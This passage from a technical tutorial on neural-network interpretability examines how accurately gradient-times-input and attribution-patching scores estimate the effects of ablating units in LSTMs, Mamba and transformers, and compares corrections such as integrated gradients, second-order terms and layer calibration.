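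Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in the attention weights of transformers, which barely respond to small changes when a model attends almost entirely to one word. They recomputed the attention weights exactly for each replaced value and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all the attention components together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. The same method can be applied to an LSTM's gates by computing how much each gate's value would change without the unit, then multiplying that change by the gradient of the target with respect to the gate. In the network with 168 hidden units, this means evaluating 112,896 gate and candidate values per step, one for each recurrent weight. The result would be exact for the forget gate in the example, provided the output depended linearly on that gate.

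### One state on both sides of a product

Saturation usually makes scores too small, but gating can make them too large. If a state feeds both a gate and the signal that the gate multiplies, the output can grow as the square of the state. With f(a) = ka², the slope at a is 2ka, so the score is 2ka², exactly twice the ka² that zeroing the unit removes. The chain rule counts the full product once for the path through the gate and again for the path through the signal, although cutting either path alone would bring the product to zero.

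Recurrent networks often multiply two quantities that depend on the same previous state. In an LSTM, the previous hidden state enters both the input gate and the candidate value that the gate multiplies. The forget gate multiplies the previous cell value and also depends on that value through the hidden state. In a GRU, the reset gate depends on the same hidden state that it scales.

Real gates do not follow a square exactly, and the size of the error depends on where the gate is on its curve. Take a signal a multiplied by a gate σ(6a − 3). At a = 0.5 the gate is half open, the product is 0.25 and the score is 0.625, two and a half times the effect. At a = 1 the gate is almost fully open and responds little to further changes in a, so the score is only 1.28 times the effect. The score can therefore overrate a unit on inputs where its gate is partly open but be about right when the gate is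 wide open.

One can also design the network to avoid these products. RUDDER (2018), a reinforcement-learning method that redistributes a delayed reward over the steps that led to it, uses a restricted LSTM to keep attributions well behaved. If an LSTM has no forget gate, its input gate receives only the previous hidden state, and its candidate values depend only on the current input, then no state feeds into both factors of a product in the cell update. These restrictions have to be built in before training, so they don't help explain an ordinary LSTM that already exists.

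### Measured errors in transformers

All the measurements of the estimates' errors come from transformers. The formula is the same there, but the curvature comes from attention, normalisation and feed-forward layers instead of recurrent gates. Most of the tests also use replacement values from a contrasting prompt, so their results apply to attribution patching rather than the plain score.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy used the estimate to find the parts of a transformer that carry out a task. Kramár and colleagues then tested how well it ranks components in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any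 alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components and splitting up the groups with large effects. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated. It missed a small minority of components, some of which had large effects.

They traced the misses to cancellation as well as saturation. A component can raise the target directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which takes one backward pass per layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Cancellation tended to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so the remedy helped less when they averaged over many pairs. A recurrent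 unit can have the same problem if it affects the output both directly and through the next state.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average absolute error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of measured effects. In one task, where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, an attention head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

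They also found that correcting a score with the local activation function alone produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. The curvature of the whole network with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). For an LSTM, this means that the factor 2c/sinh(2c) is not a suitable correction for scores at earlier steps, where the cell's value still has to pass through later gates. At the last step, everything after the tanh is linear, so the only curvature comes from the tanh itself.

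The errors are uneven across components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, give a small GPT-2 example in which four components account for 80 per cent of the test error. The same components had large errors on other prompts for the same task, and their errors kept the same sign.

### Agreement and arithmetic

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared the estimate with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over the path between two activations. Their input-times-gradient baseline multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations on two prompts, as attribution patching does. They tested it in Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks and four tasks involving arithmetic with numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

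They kept the top-ranked components as they were, replaced all the others with their values from the contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the normal difference between the two answers' logits remained. Their main metric is the area under the curve of this measurement as the number of kept components grows. It does not measure the error for each component. Higher values are better and can exceed 1.

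| Components ranked | Tasks | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | Agreement | 1.10 to 1.26 | 1.10 to 1.27 | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | Arithmetic | 0.14 on all four | 0.91 to 1.20 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Single feed-forward neurons | Agreement | 1.51 to 1.92 | 1.60 to 1.94 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
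| Single feed-forward neurons | Arithmetic | 1.00 to 1.60 | 0.99 to 1.41 | 0.24 to 0.26 |

With heads and whole blocks, input times gradient matched integrated gradients on agreement but did worse than a random order on arithmetic. It did not fail this way with single neurons. On a related benchmark, Arora and colleagues found that the gradient methods with poor results ranked attention heads similarly to their own, better method but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. This is consistent with the Taylor error, which grows with the square of the change, since replacing a whole block changes far more than replacing one neuron. Kramár and colleagues cite a similar, earlier conjecture by Nanda. The same reasoning gives a reason to expect better estimates for single units of a recurrent network than for a whole state vector.

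The neuron results look less favourable on the metric Arora and colleagues call compactness, which gives more weight to small sets. It measures how often the network still prefers its original answer when it keeps only a few components. On arithmetic, input times gradient scored 0.27 to 0.38 for neurons, against 0.49 to 0.55 for integrated gradients. Input times gradient found enough of the useful neurons to do well with large sets, but it ranked fewer of them at the very top than integrated gradients did.

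The sharp drop in scores on arithmetic may also depend on details of the method. On addition and subtraction in the related benchmark, input times gradient scored 0.26 and 0.30, while a separate attribution-patching baseline scored 0.95 and 0.94. A high score on this metric also does not prove that the estimates for single components are accurate, because even exact single effects do not show which components work well together. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, ranking components by exact patching, one at a time, scored 0.42 in Llama, while integrated gradients with ten steps scored 1.52.

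Arora and colleagues also repeated the comparison with zero ablation, the replacement that the plain score assumes. Gradient methods that had worked well with values from a contrasting prompt did much worse with zeros. Success with attribution patching is therefore weak evidence for the plain score, even in the same model.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

A single gradient misses the changes of slope between a and the baseline r. Integrated gradients take the average slope along the straight path between them and multiply it by the distance:

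```
(a − r) · ∫₀¹ f'(r + t(a − r)) dt  =  f(a) − f(r)
```

For one unit, this score equals the ablation effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, one evaluates the gradient at a few points. For the saturated cell at c = 3, with w = o = 1, five evenly spaced points give 0.995, which matches the true effect to three decimals, while the plain gradient-times-input score is 0.03.

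Applied to one unit at a time, however, the method saves no computation, because ten steps take ten backward passes and ablating the unit takes one forward pass. It saves computation when many units move along the path together and their gradients are all read off at once, but a unit's score may then not match the effect of removing that unit alone. For example, if y = ab and both units are at 1, setting either to zero lowers y by 1. If both move from 0 to 1 together, each gets an integrated gradient of ½, and the two scores add up to the effect of removing both.

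Recurrent networks add a complication because they compute later states from earlier ones. One can move the whole state at one time step along the path and rerun the network from there. For the LSTM with 168 hidden units and a review of 52 words, using ten points on the path at each time step takes 520 forward and backward passes, compared with 17,472 single ablations.

Conductance is cheaper still. It is the more elaborate measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues used to rank the filters of their image classifier. It moves the network's input, rather than its hidden units, from a baseline such as all-zero word vectors to the actual values. Every hidden unit then follows its own course from its value on the baseline input to its normal value, and its conductance adds up gradient times change along that course:

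```
conductance  =  ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a) · (da/dt) dt
```

Computing conductance with ten points on the path takes ten forward and backward passes for all units at all time steps. A unit's baseline is its value on the blank input, which may not be zero or typical, so conductance does not estimate the effect of zero ablation. Conductance also measures what happens when all units change together.

Dhamdhere and colleagues justified conductance partly by showing that removing the filters it ranked highest soon changed the classifier's answer. Conductance did less well in a comparison by Arora and colleagues, averaging 0.83 over twelve combinations of model and task, against 0.46 for input times gradient and 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. On addition and subtraction, it did no better than input times gradient. Conductance used half as many backward passes as integrated gradients, which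 may explain part of the gap between them, because integrated gradients also fell to 0.82 with half the passes. Going from ten steps to thirty brought no further gain.

### Second-order corrections and curvature checks

Another remedy estimates the missing term of the Taylor expansion. Replacing f″(ξ), whose location is unknown, with the curvature at the unit's actual value gives

```
f(a) − f(0)  ≈  a f'(a)  −  ½ a² f''(a)
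```

Zhang and Wang compute the curvature with a Hessian-vector product. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and the product of this matrix with one vector can be found by differentiating the gradient again, without building the matrix. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate, which gives a reliability score. A value near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself. For the last-step cell, the reliability score works out to c·tanh(c). With w = o = 1, the methods compare as follows:

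| Cell value | True effect | Plain score | With second-order term | Integrated gradients, 5 points | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 2.99 |

In this example, the correction removes most of the error at c = 1 but very little at c = 3, because the curvature is also close to zero deep in the flat region. The reliability score still flags the cell correctly.

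Zhang and Wang report a comparable failure in Pythia-410M, where a single correction step roughly doubled the error. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting at each one brought it below the original level. Their errors, in per cent, include the following:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five correction steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
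| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The last two rows are puzzling. Zhang and Wang applied integrated gradients to one attention head at a time, so the result should approach the measured effect as the steps get finer. But the error on the name task in Pythia-410M was still 18.8 per cent at about forty steps. Part of the error therefore probably comes from something other than curvature, and more gradient evaluations would not remove that part.

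The reliability score catches most large errors but also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, but only 36 per cent of those were off by that much. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 kept 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting them all, with 28 per cent of the computation.

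According to Zhang and Wang, correcting one component's score takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and each component needs its own correction. On models of 8 billion parameters or more, a single step for every head took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. Exact ablation of one component takes a single forward pass, and a recurrent network only has to rerun the steps after the ablation. For measuring one unit's effect, ablating the unit takes less compute and is more accurate than correcting its score.

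Curvature checks make more sense when they cover all units at once. Zhang and colleagues draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for every unit, multiply the Hessian by this vector of signs, and then multiply each entry of the result by the same unit's sign. The average over many draws is each unit's own second derivative. Each draw takes one Hessian-vector product however many units there are, but interactions between units add noise. On factual recall, with 128 measurements per prompt, using these estimates to choose which components to measure exactly lowered the error by 31 to 35 per cent compared with measuring those with the largest estimated effects, for the same total compute. With only 16 measurements per prompt, the method increased the error.

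### Exact ablation of a shortlist

The most direct remedy is to use the scores only to shortlist units, then ablate those units. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching components in descending order of their estimated effect. Ablation soon reveals when a shortlisted unit's score was inflated, but it can't reveal units whose scores were too low to make the shortlist. To limit the risk of missing such units, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the effect any one of them could still have.

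The ablations can also improve the estimates for units that were not ablated. Zhang and colleagues measured a sample of neurons with small, medium and large estimated effects, took the median error, and shifted the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by that amount. They used the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, with 256 measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same running time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative, because using the median error of the largest estimates alone made the result worse in eight of nine settings.

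This common shift works because most of the errors on one prompt have the same sign. That seems less likely in an LSTM with saturated cells, because saturation shrinks positive and negative contributions alike. The score is then too low for cells that raise the target and too high for cells that lower it, so the median error could be close to zero even if the individual errors are large.

A correction learned separately for each unit would not have this weakness, provided the error in the unit's score is consistent across most inputs. Zhang and colleagues tried such corrections for attention heads, learning each head's average error from some prompts and using it to correct the scores on others. On factual recall, the error in the heads' average effects fell by 75 to 79 per cent. On the name-choosing task, it rose by 52 per cent in one of two models, so the correction needs to be checked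 on held-out inputs. Where the correction helps, it saves computation only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, and for smaller analyses they found it better to use the computation for more ablations.

For the LSTM with 336 state values per word, 256 ablations cover about 1.5 per cent of the values in a 52-word review. A shortlist of only the highest scores tends to leave out saturated cells, whose scores are close to zero. Those cells are easy to find without a gradient because their values are large. Adding cells with absolute values above about 2 to the shortlist takes one extra forward pass per cell.

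## Comparing scores between layers and time steps

A shortlist drawn from a whole network ranks units from different layers and time steps together. In principle, their scores can be compared directly, because a score of 0.4 predicts the same drop in the target wherever the unit is. But the typical size of a layer's scores also depends on the layer's width and on the operations between the layer and the output, some of which change the scores without changing the effects of removing units.

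### Euler's theorem and the width of a layer

A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λᵏ. Differentiating that statement with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

```
f(λa) = λᵏ f(a)      implies      Σ_i a_i ∂f/∂a_i = k f(a)
```

If a is the vector of a layer's activations at one time step and f is the target quantity, the sum in the theorem is the layer sum, the total of the layer's gradient-times-input scores.

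The simplest case is a feedforward network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling a layer's activations doubles everything after it. The degree is therefore 1, and the scores in each layer add up to the output. If the output is 6, the scores average 0.6 in a layer of 10 units and 0.01 in a layer of 600, even though zeroing either layer removes the whole output.

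A wide layer may also use many units to do what a narrow layer does with one. Suppose one unit in a narrow layer carries a piece of information, and a hundred identical units in a later, wide layer carry it too. The single unit scores a hundred times as high as each copy. This difference correctly predicts the effect of removing one unit, but the network's output depends equally on the information at both stages.

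*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proved the same law for weights multiplied by their gradients. In a feedforward network, a unit's score equals the sum of the scores of its outgoing weights. In a simple fully connected network, the total score is the same for every layer, so the average score of a weight is inversely proportional to the number of weights in its layer. Pruning methods that remove the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network therefore remove the most from the largest layer. At high compression they can delete that layer entirely, which leaves a network that cannot be trained.

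In a ReLU network with biases, the output equals the layer sum plus the contributions of all biases in later layers, where each contribution is the bias times its gradient. For example, an output of 6 might consist of a layer sum of 4 plus 2 from later biases. Earlier layers have more biases after them, so layer sums can differ with depth even when all layers have the same width.

### Products and normalisation

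Multiplication raises the degree k. If a layer supplies both factors of a product, doubling its activations quadruples the product, so k = 2 and the layer's scores sum to twice the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example y = x₁x₂x₃, with factors of 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any factor to zero reduces it to zero. Each factor's gradient-times-input score is also 24, so the scores sum to 72, three times the output. A single unit that feeds both sides of a product can itself score too high, as with the gated signals in the previous section.

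Normalisation lowers the degree to zero. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged. By Euler's theorem, the scores before the normalisation sum to zero if every path to the output passes through it. In practice, the divisor contains a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact relation, which simplifies to

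```
layer sum before  =  ε / (ε + variance)  ×  layer sum after
```

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the scores before the normalisation nearly cancel, and their sum is about a hundred-thousandth of the sum of the scores after it. A connection that skips the normalisation adds a term that does not cancel.

Individual scores before a normalisation need not be small, but they can misrepresent how much each unit matters. For example, if two activations, 3 and 4, are both divided by the length of the vector, 5, and the target is the first result, 0.6, their scores are 0.384 and −0.384. Judged by the size of their scores, the two units matter equally, but zeroing the first lowers the target by 0.6, while zeroing the second raises it by 0.4, to 1.

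Ali and colleagues restore the sum by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In this example, the scores become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. The first score is now exact, but the second is 0 because that unit influences the target only through the divisor. So a layer's scores can add up to the output without matching the effects of ablations.

### Why an LSTM has no fixed layer sum

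An LSTM's sigmoids and tanhs are not homogeneous of any degree. Doubling the state can fully open a half-open gate but barely changes one that is already open, so the ratio of layer sum to output varies between inputs. The biases and later words also contribute to the output, even when the state is zero. The last hidden state is an exception when a linear layer reads it, because its scores then sum to the output minus the readout bias. The cell scores at the same step generally have a different sum, because saturation shrinks each score by its own factor.

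A layer sum has no fixed value, but it is the rate at which the target changes when the whole vector is scaled up or down. Shrinking the vector by 1 per cent lowers the target by about 0.01 times the layer sum, which one extra forward pass can confirm.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made exactly this change to the memory of game-playing agents. Each agent had an LSTM with 256 units, followed by a layer that gave one logit per action and an estimate of future reward. They shrank the cell vector by 1 per cent and recorded half the sum of the squared changes in the action logits. To first order, that is

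```
½ × 0.01² × Σ over actions (layer sum for that action's logit)²
```

For two actions with layer sums of 30 and −10, the logits change by −0.3 and 0.1, and the measure is 0.05.

In Pong and Breakout, the measure was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. In SpaceInvaders the pattern was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary, because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at the moment of contact, whether or not it concerns memory. The formula also lets scores of 5 and −5 from two cells cancel, so the measure can be close to zero while both cells are essential. It counts an equal shift in all the logits, even though such a shift does not change the agent's choice of action. It can also miss deeply saturated cells, because they respond very little to a change of 1 per cent.

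### Two kinds of decay over time

Scores often shrink towards the beginning of a sequence. Suppose the output depends linearly on a cell's value at the last step, with a weight of 1, and the forget gate stays at 0.9. A cell value of 1 at the last step scores 1. The same value twenty steps earlier has a gradient of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it scores 0.12. This small score matches the value's small effect, since setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.12. The forget gate removes the rest before the last step. With a forget gate of 0.99, the score would be 0.82.

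In other cases the gradient vanishes although the network still retains the information. An example is a tanh unit whose only input is its own previous value, with weight 2, so that h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}). Once its value reaches 0.96, it stays there. Tanh is almost flat there, so the slope from one step to the next is only 0.17, and over twenty steps the gradient shrinks to less than 10⁻¹⁵. But if the unit is set to zero at any step, it stays at zero from then on.

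| Twenty steps before the end | Value | Gradient | Score | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with forget gate 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Self-sustaining tanh unit | 0.96 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.96 |

An LSTM can also hold a value this way, by using its hidden state to rewrite the cell at each step instead of keeping the forget gate open. Ablating a few units at several distances from the output can distinguish the two kinds of decay. The effects shrink along with the scores if the network is forgetting, whereas the ratio of effect to score grows with distance if saturation is responsible.

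Gradients alone are not enough to make this distinction. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, trained a language model with 256 LSTM cells on newspaper text and computed the gradient of the cell state with respect to words read earlier. They averaged the gradient matrices over all positions and used the singular values of the averaged matrix to measure how strongly the state still depended on an earlier word. The dependence fell sharply over about five words, though some remained after more than twenty. When they replaced the model's word vectors with ones trained separately on a larger collection of text, the dependence was smaller from the start and fell less steeply.

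Part of the measured decline may come from the averaging. If an earlier word pushes a cell up in one context and down in another, the gradients cancel in the average, even though the cell retains information about the word in both. Verwimp and colleagues also measured how words influence the state, not how the state influences the output, so their curves show what the cells retain but not what the model uses.

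### The vanishing-saliency experiment

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested LSTMs on data in which they knew where the important inputs were. Each example was a series of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features. They added 1 to a block of features over a certain period for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The network had to tell the classes apart at the end of the series. They took the absolute gradient of the output with respect to each input, without multiplying by the input, and measured its overlap with the data on a scale where 0 means no overlap.

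| Position of the block | Accuracy of the LSTM | Overlap, LSTM | Overlap, LSTM with input attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The modified network in the last column has direct access to earlier inputs, which gives the gradient a short path to them. It classified all three datasets perfectly.

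The first row is weak evidence that gradients miss important inputs. An accuracy of 53.4 per cent is close to guessing, so the LSTM had hardly learnt to use the early block, and low gradients there may be correct. The same applies to three other datasets with the blocks arranged differently, where the LSTM's accuracy was between 49 and 52 per cent. The middle block is better evidence because the classes differ only inside it. A network with 98.6 per cent accuracy must be using that block, but its gradients did not show this.

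Even there, vanishing gradients over time are only one possible explanation. The block repeats the same evidence over forty steps, so each input may matter little by itself. The overlap measure also compares the size of the gradient with the size of the input, so unless the gradients are first rescaled, the measure can be low simply because they are small everywhere.

Ismail and colleagues attribute the decay to the forget gate. In their derivation, each step multiplies the gradient by roughly o_t(1 − tanh² c_t)f_t, once the terms that pass through the recurrent weights have vanished. This factor overstates the decay along the cell, where only the forget gate scales the gradient from step to step. With a forget gate of 1, an output gate of 0.5 and a tanh slope of 0.5, their formula cuts the gradient to a quarter at each step, but the gradient along the cell does not shrink.

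### Restoring the layer sum in Mamba

Mamba is a recent sequence model that, like an LSTM, carries a state from step to step. Its central component updates the state h and produces an output y as follows:

```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

The matrices A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the current input, so the input affects what the model keeps, somewhat as it does through an LSTM's gates. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces gradient-times-input scores back through this architecture and identifies three places where their sum changes.

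The first discrepancy comes from the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number x by its sigmoid σ(x) to give y. The score before the function equals the score after it plus an extra term, ∂f/∂y · σ′(x) · x², because x also acts through the sigmoid. The second comes from the state update, where the input affects both the signal and the matrices that multiply it. The third arises because each block multiplies the output of the state update by a gate computed from the same input. With the other two discrepancies removed, this product has degree 2 in the input, so it doubles the sum of the scores.

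Their repair changes the backward pass without changing the model's predictions. It treats the sigmoid inside SiLU, the matrices A_t, B_t and C_t, and half of the gated product as constants. The last of these halves the scores that pass through the product. One then computes gradient times input as usual. On a film-review classifier and an image classifier, the sum of the original scores was far from the output, and the repair removed most of the gap. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the rest to biases.

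To test whether the repaired scores were also more useful, they deleted inputs in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. Higher is better, and a random order gives about 0. The results for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and for an image model were:

| Method | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
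| Gradient times input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.857 | 1.217 |
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-update repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The repair to the state update mattered most by far. Plain gradient times input did no better than chance on images, and it did much worse than chance in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that classified short biographies by occupation (−1.434, against 7.083 with the repairs). These results are for scores of words and pixels. State units are easier to score, because the three matrices and the gate depend on the layer's input and not on its state. The computation is linear in the state up to the end of that layer, so errors in a state unit's score come from later layers.

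The correct total can be divided among the inputs in more than one way. Treating the whole gate as a constant would also remove the doubling, but it gave only 1.577 on film reviews and 3.592 on images. You et al. make a related objection using a product of three numbers. A rule that splits the output equally at every multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with x₂ and x₃. Both sets add up to 24, but removing any one factor lowers the output by 24. The plain scores have the wrong sum but predict all three ablations correctly.

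Whether to halve a product's scores therefore depends on where its factors come from. Halving corrects the score of a unit that supplies both factors, as when y = a², but makes the scores too low when two separate units each supply one factor. Which rule does better also depends on the test. In the transformer BERT, You and colleagues compared the equal-splitting rule with that of Ali and colleagues, which gives attention weights no score. The equal-splitting rule did better when they inserted or deleted many words in order of score, but Ali and colleagues' rule agreed better with the effects of removing words one at a time.

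The repaired scores also don't keep a recurrent state's layer sum constant over time. In Mamba, the scores of the state at step t−1 and the input at step t have the same total as the scores of the state at step t and the layer's output at step t−1. The state's layer sum therefore changes as new inputs contribute and as the target draws on earlier outputs. A small layer sum near the start of a review may mean that the decisive words come later.

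### Rescaling the scores

Pruning studies have long had to compare units from different layers. In their 2016 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues removed every feature map of several image networks in turn and compared the absolute change in the loss with the absolute score. They also tried dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. The rank correlations between score and ablation were:

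| Network and images | Within a layer | All layers, raw | All layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Raw scores ranked the feature maps well within a layer but badly across layers, and rescaling fixed most of the problem. At least part of the problem probably arose because each map's score was the average of activation times gradient over its locations, whereas removing a map removes the total. Maps in the first layers of VGG-16 have 256 times as many locations as those in the last, so averaging shrinks their scores far more. For whole channels of a convolutional LSTM, adding the signed scores over locations avoids this mistake.

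Later work by Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, supports this explanation. They placed one multiplier on each whole map and used the gradient with respect to that multiplier, which adds up the contributions from all locations. They report that the resulting scores have correlations above 0.93 with measured importance in ImageNet classifiers, without rescaling by layer. They also criticise the earlier rescaling for assuming that all layers are equally important, and report that it fails in networks with skip connections, where signals can bypass a layer.

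Ranking units within each layer is the most drastic kind of rescaling. It removes any factor shared by all the layer's scores, but also discards the size of the gaps between those scores and all information about whether the layer matters. Choosing the top 10 per cent of every layer adds another distortion, because it selects one unit from a layer of ten and a hundred from a layer of a thousand. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes a similar problem in pruning, where removing the same fraction of each layer pushes the smallest layer towards collapse first.

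Dividing each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores in its layer keeps the proportions within the layer. It still gives every layer a total of 1, and a unit's share changes whenever the other units' scores do. Putting every layer on the same scale may be useful for pruning. The score in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) divides a squared weight by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large. Exactly one connection per layer gets the maximum score of 1, so pruning never removes all of a layer's connections. This is a disadvantage when looking for the units behind a decision, because the top connection of an irrelevant layer gets the same score as that of a vital one.

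Calibration uses ablations to measure how far off each layer's scores are. One ablates about ten units per layer, chosen across the range of scores, divides their total absolute effect by their total absolute score, and multiplies all the layer's scores by that ratio. This keeps real differences between layers. It also addresses a problem raised in *FAIR-Pruner* (2025), which cites earlier findings that first-order scores can be inaccurate in some layers, especially deeper ones, where removing low-scoring units can still noticeably increase the loss.

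An invented example shows how the three methods differ. Two recurrent layers, A and B, both feed the output, which is a difference of 3.0 between two logits. The table gives the scores of the layers' units at one step shortly before the end. The calibration uses only the ablations of A2 and B2, which give ratios of 0.8 and 1.2.

| Unit | Score | Rank in layer | Share of layer total | Calibrated score | Effect of zeroing |
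|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.00 | 1 | 57% | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| A2 | 2.00 | 2 | 29% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| A3 | 1.00 | 3 | 14% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 1 | 63% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| B2 | 0.02 | 2 | 25% | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| B3 | 0.01 | 3 | 13% | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Ranking within layers puts B1 level with A1, and the shares put it first. But zeroing A1 reverses the network's answer, while zeroing B1 lowers the difference by only 0.06. Even A3, last in its layer, has fifteen times the effect of B1. The raw scores give the right order here because layer B's low scores reflect how little it affects the output. Rescaling by layer helps only when the scores of whole layers are too high or too low compared with ablations, and you can't tell whether they are from the scores alone.

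Calibration requires extra runs and assumes that the ratio of effect to score is the same across a layer. This assumption fails for LSTM cells, where the ratio depends on how saturated each cell is. Grouping the cells by absolute value and calibrating each group separately reduces the error. The ratios can also change with distance from the output, as they do for the self-sustaining unit. For a network with two LSTM layers, calibrating the hidden and cell states separately in five stretches of the sequence, with ten units per calibration, takes 200 ablations per input. Multiplying by a ratio cannot correct a score that is practically zero, so units with such scores still need their own ablations.

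## Testing the ranking by ablation

Testing a ranking requires a prediction that could be false. Before running any ablations, one might predict that removing the ten highest-scoring units will lower accuracy on new examples more than removing any of 19 random groups of ten units from the same layer. If the scores were unrelated to the units' effect on accuracy, removing the top group would cause the largest drop about one time in twenty. Removing ten units from a trained network usually does some harm, so without this comparison almost any result could seem to support the ranking.

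### Choosing the ablation

Ablation can test whether the score accurately estimates the effect of a change or whether it identifies the units that matter for behaviour, and a ranking may pass one test but fail the other. The first test should make exactly the change that the score assumes, such as zeroing one unit at one time step, and measure the same quantity that the score was computed for. The second can use whichever ablation best represents the loss of the unit.

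Zero is often a poor replacement value for testing how much a component matters to behaviour. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value itself causes, because later layers respond as they would to a different input or because the value is unlike anything they received in training. Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage and attributed any additional damage from other replacement values to spoofing.

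They tried this on GPT-2 small, a transformer, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resample ablation. They also compared each method with a more targeted ablation, patching from prompts that differed only in the names. The rank correlation with patching was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable default for behavioural tests, since it needs no search.

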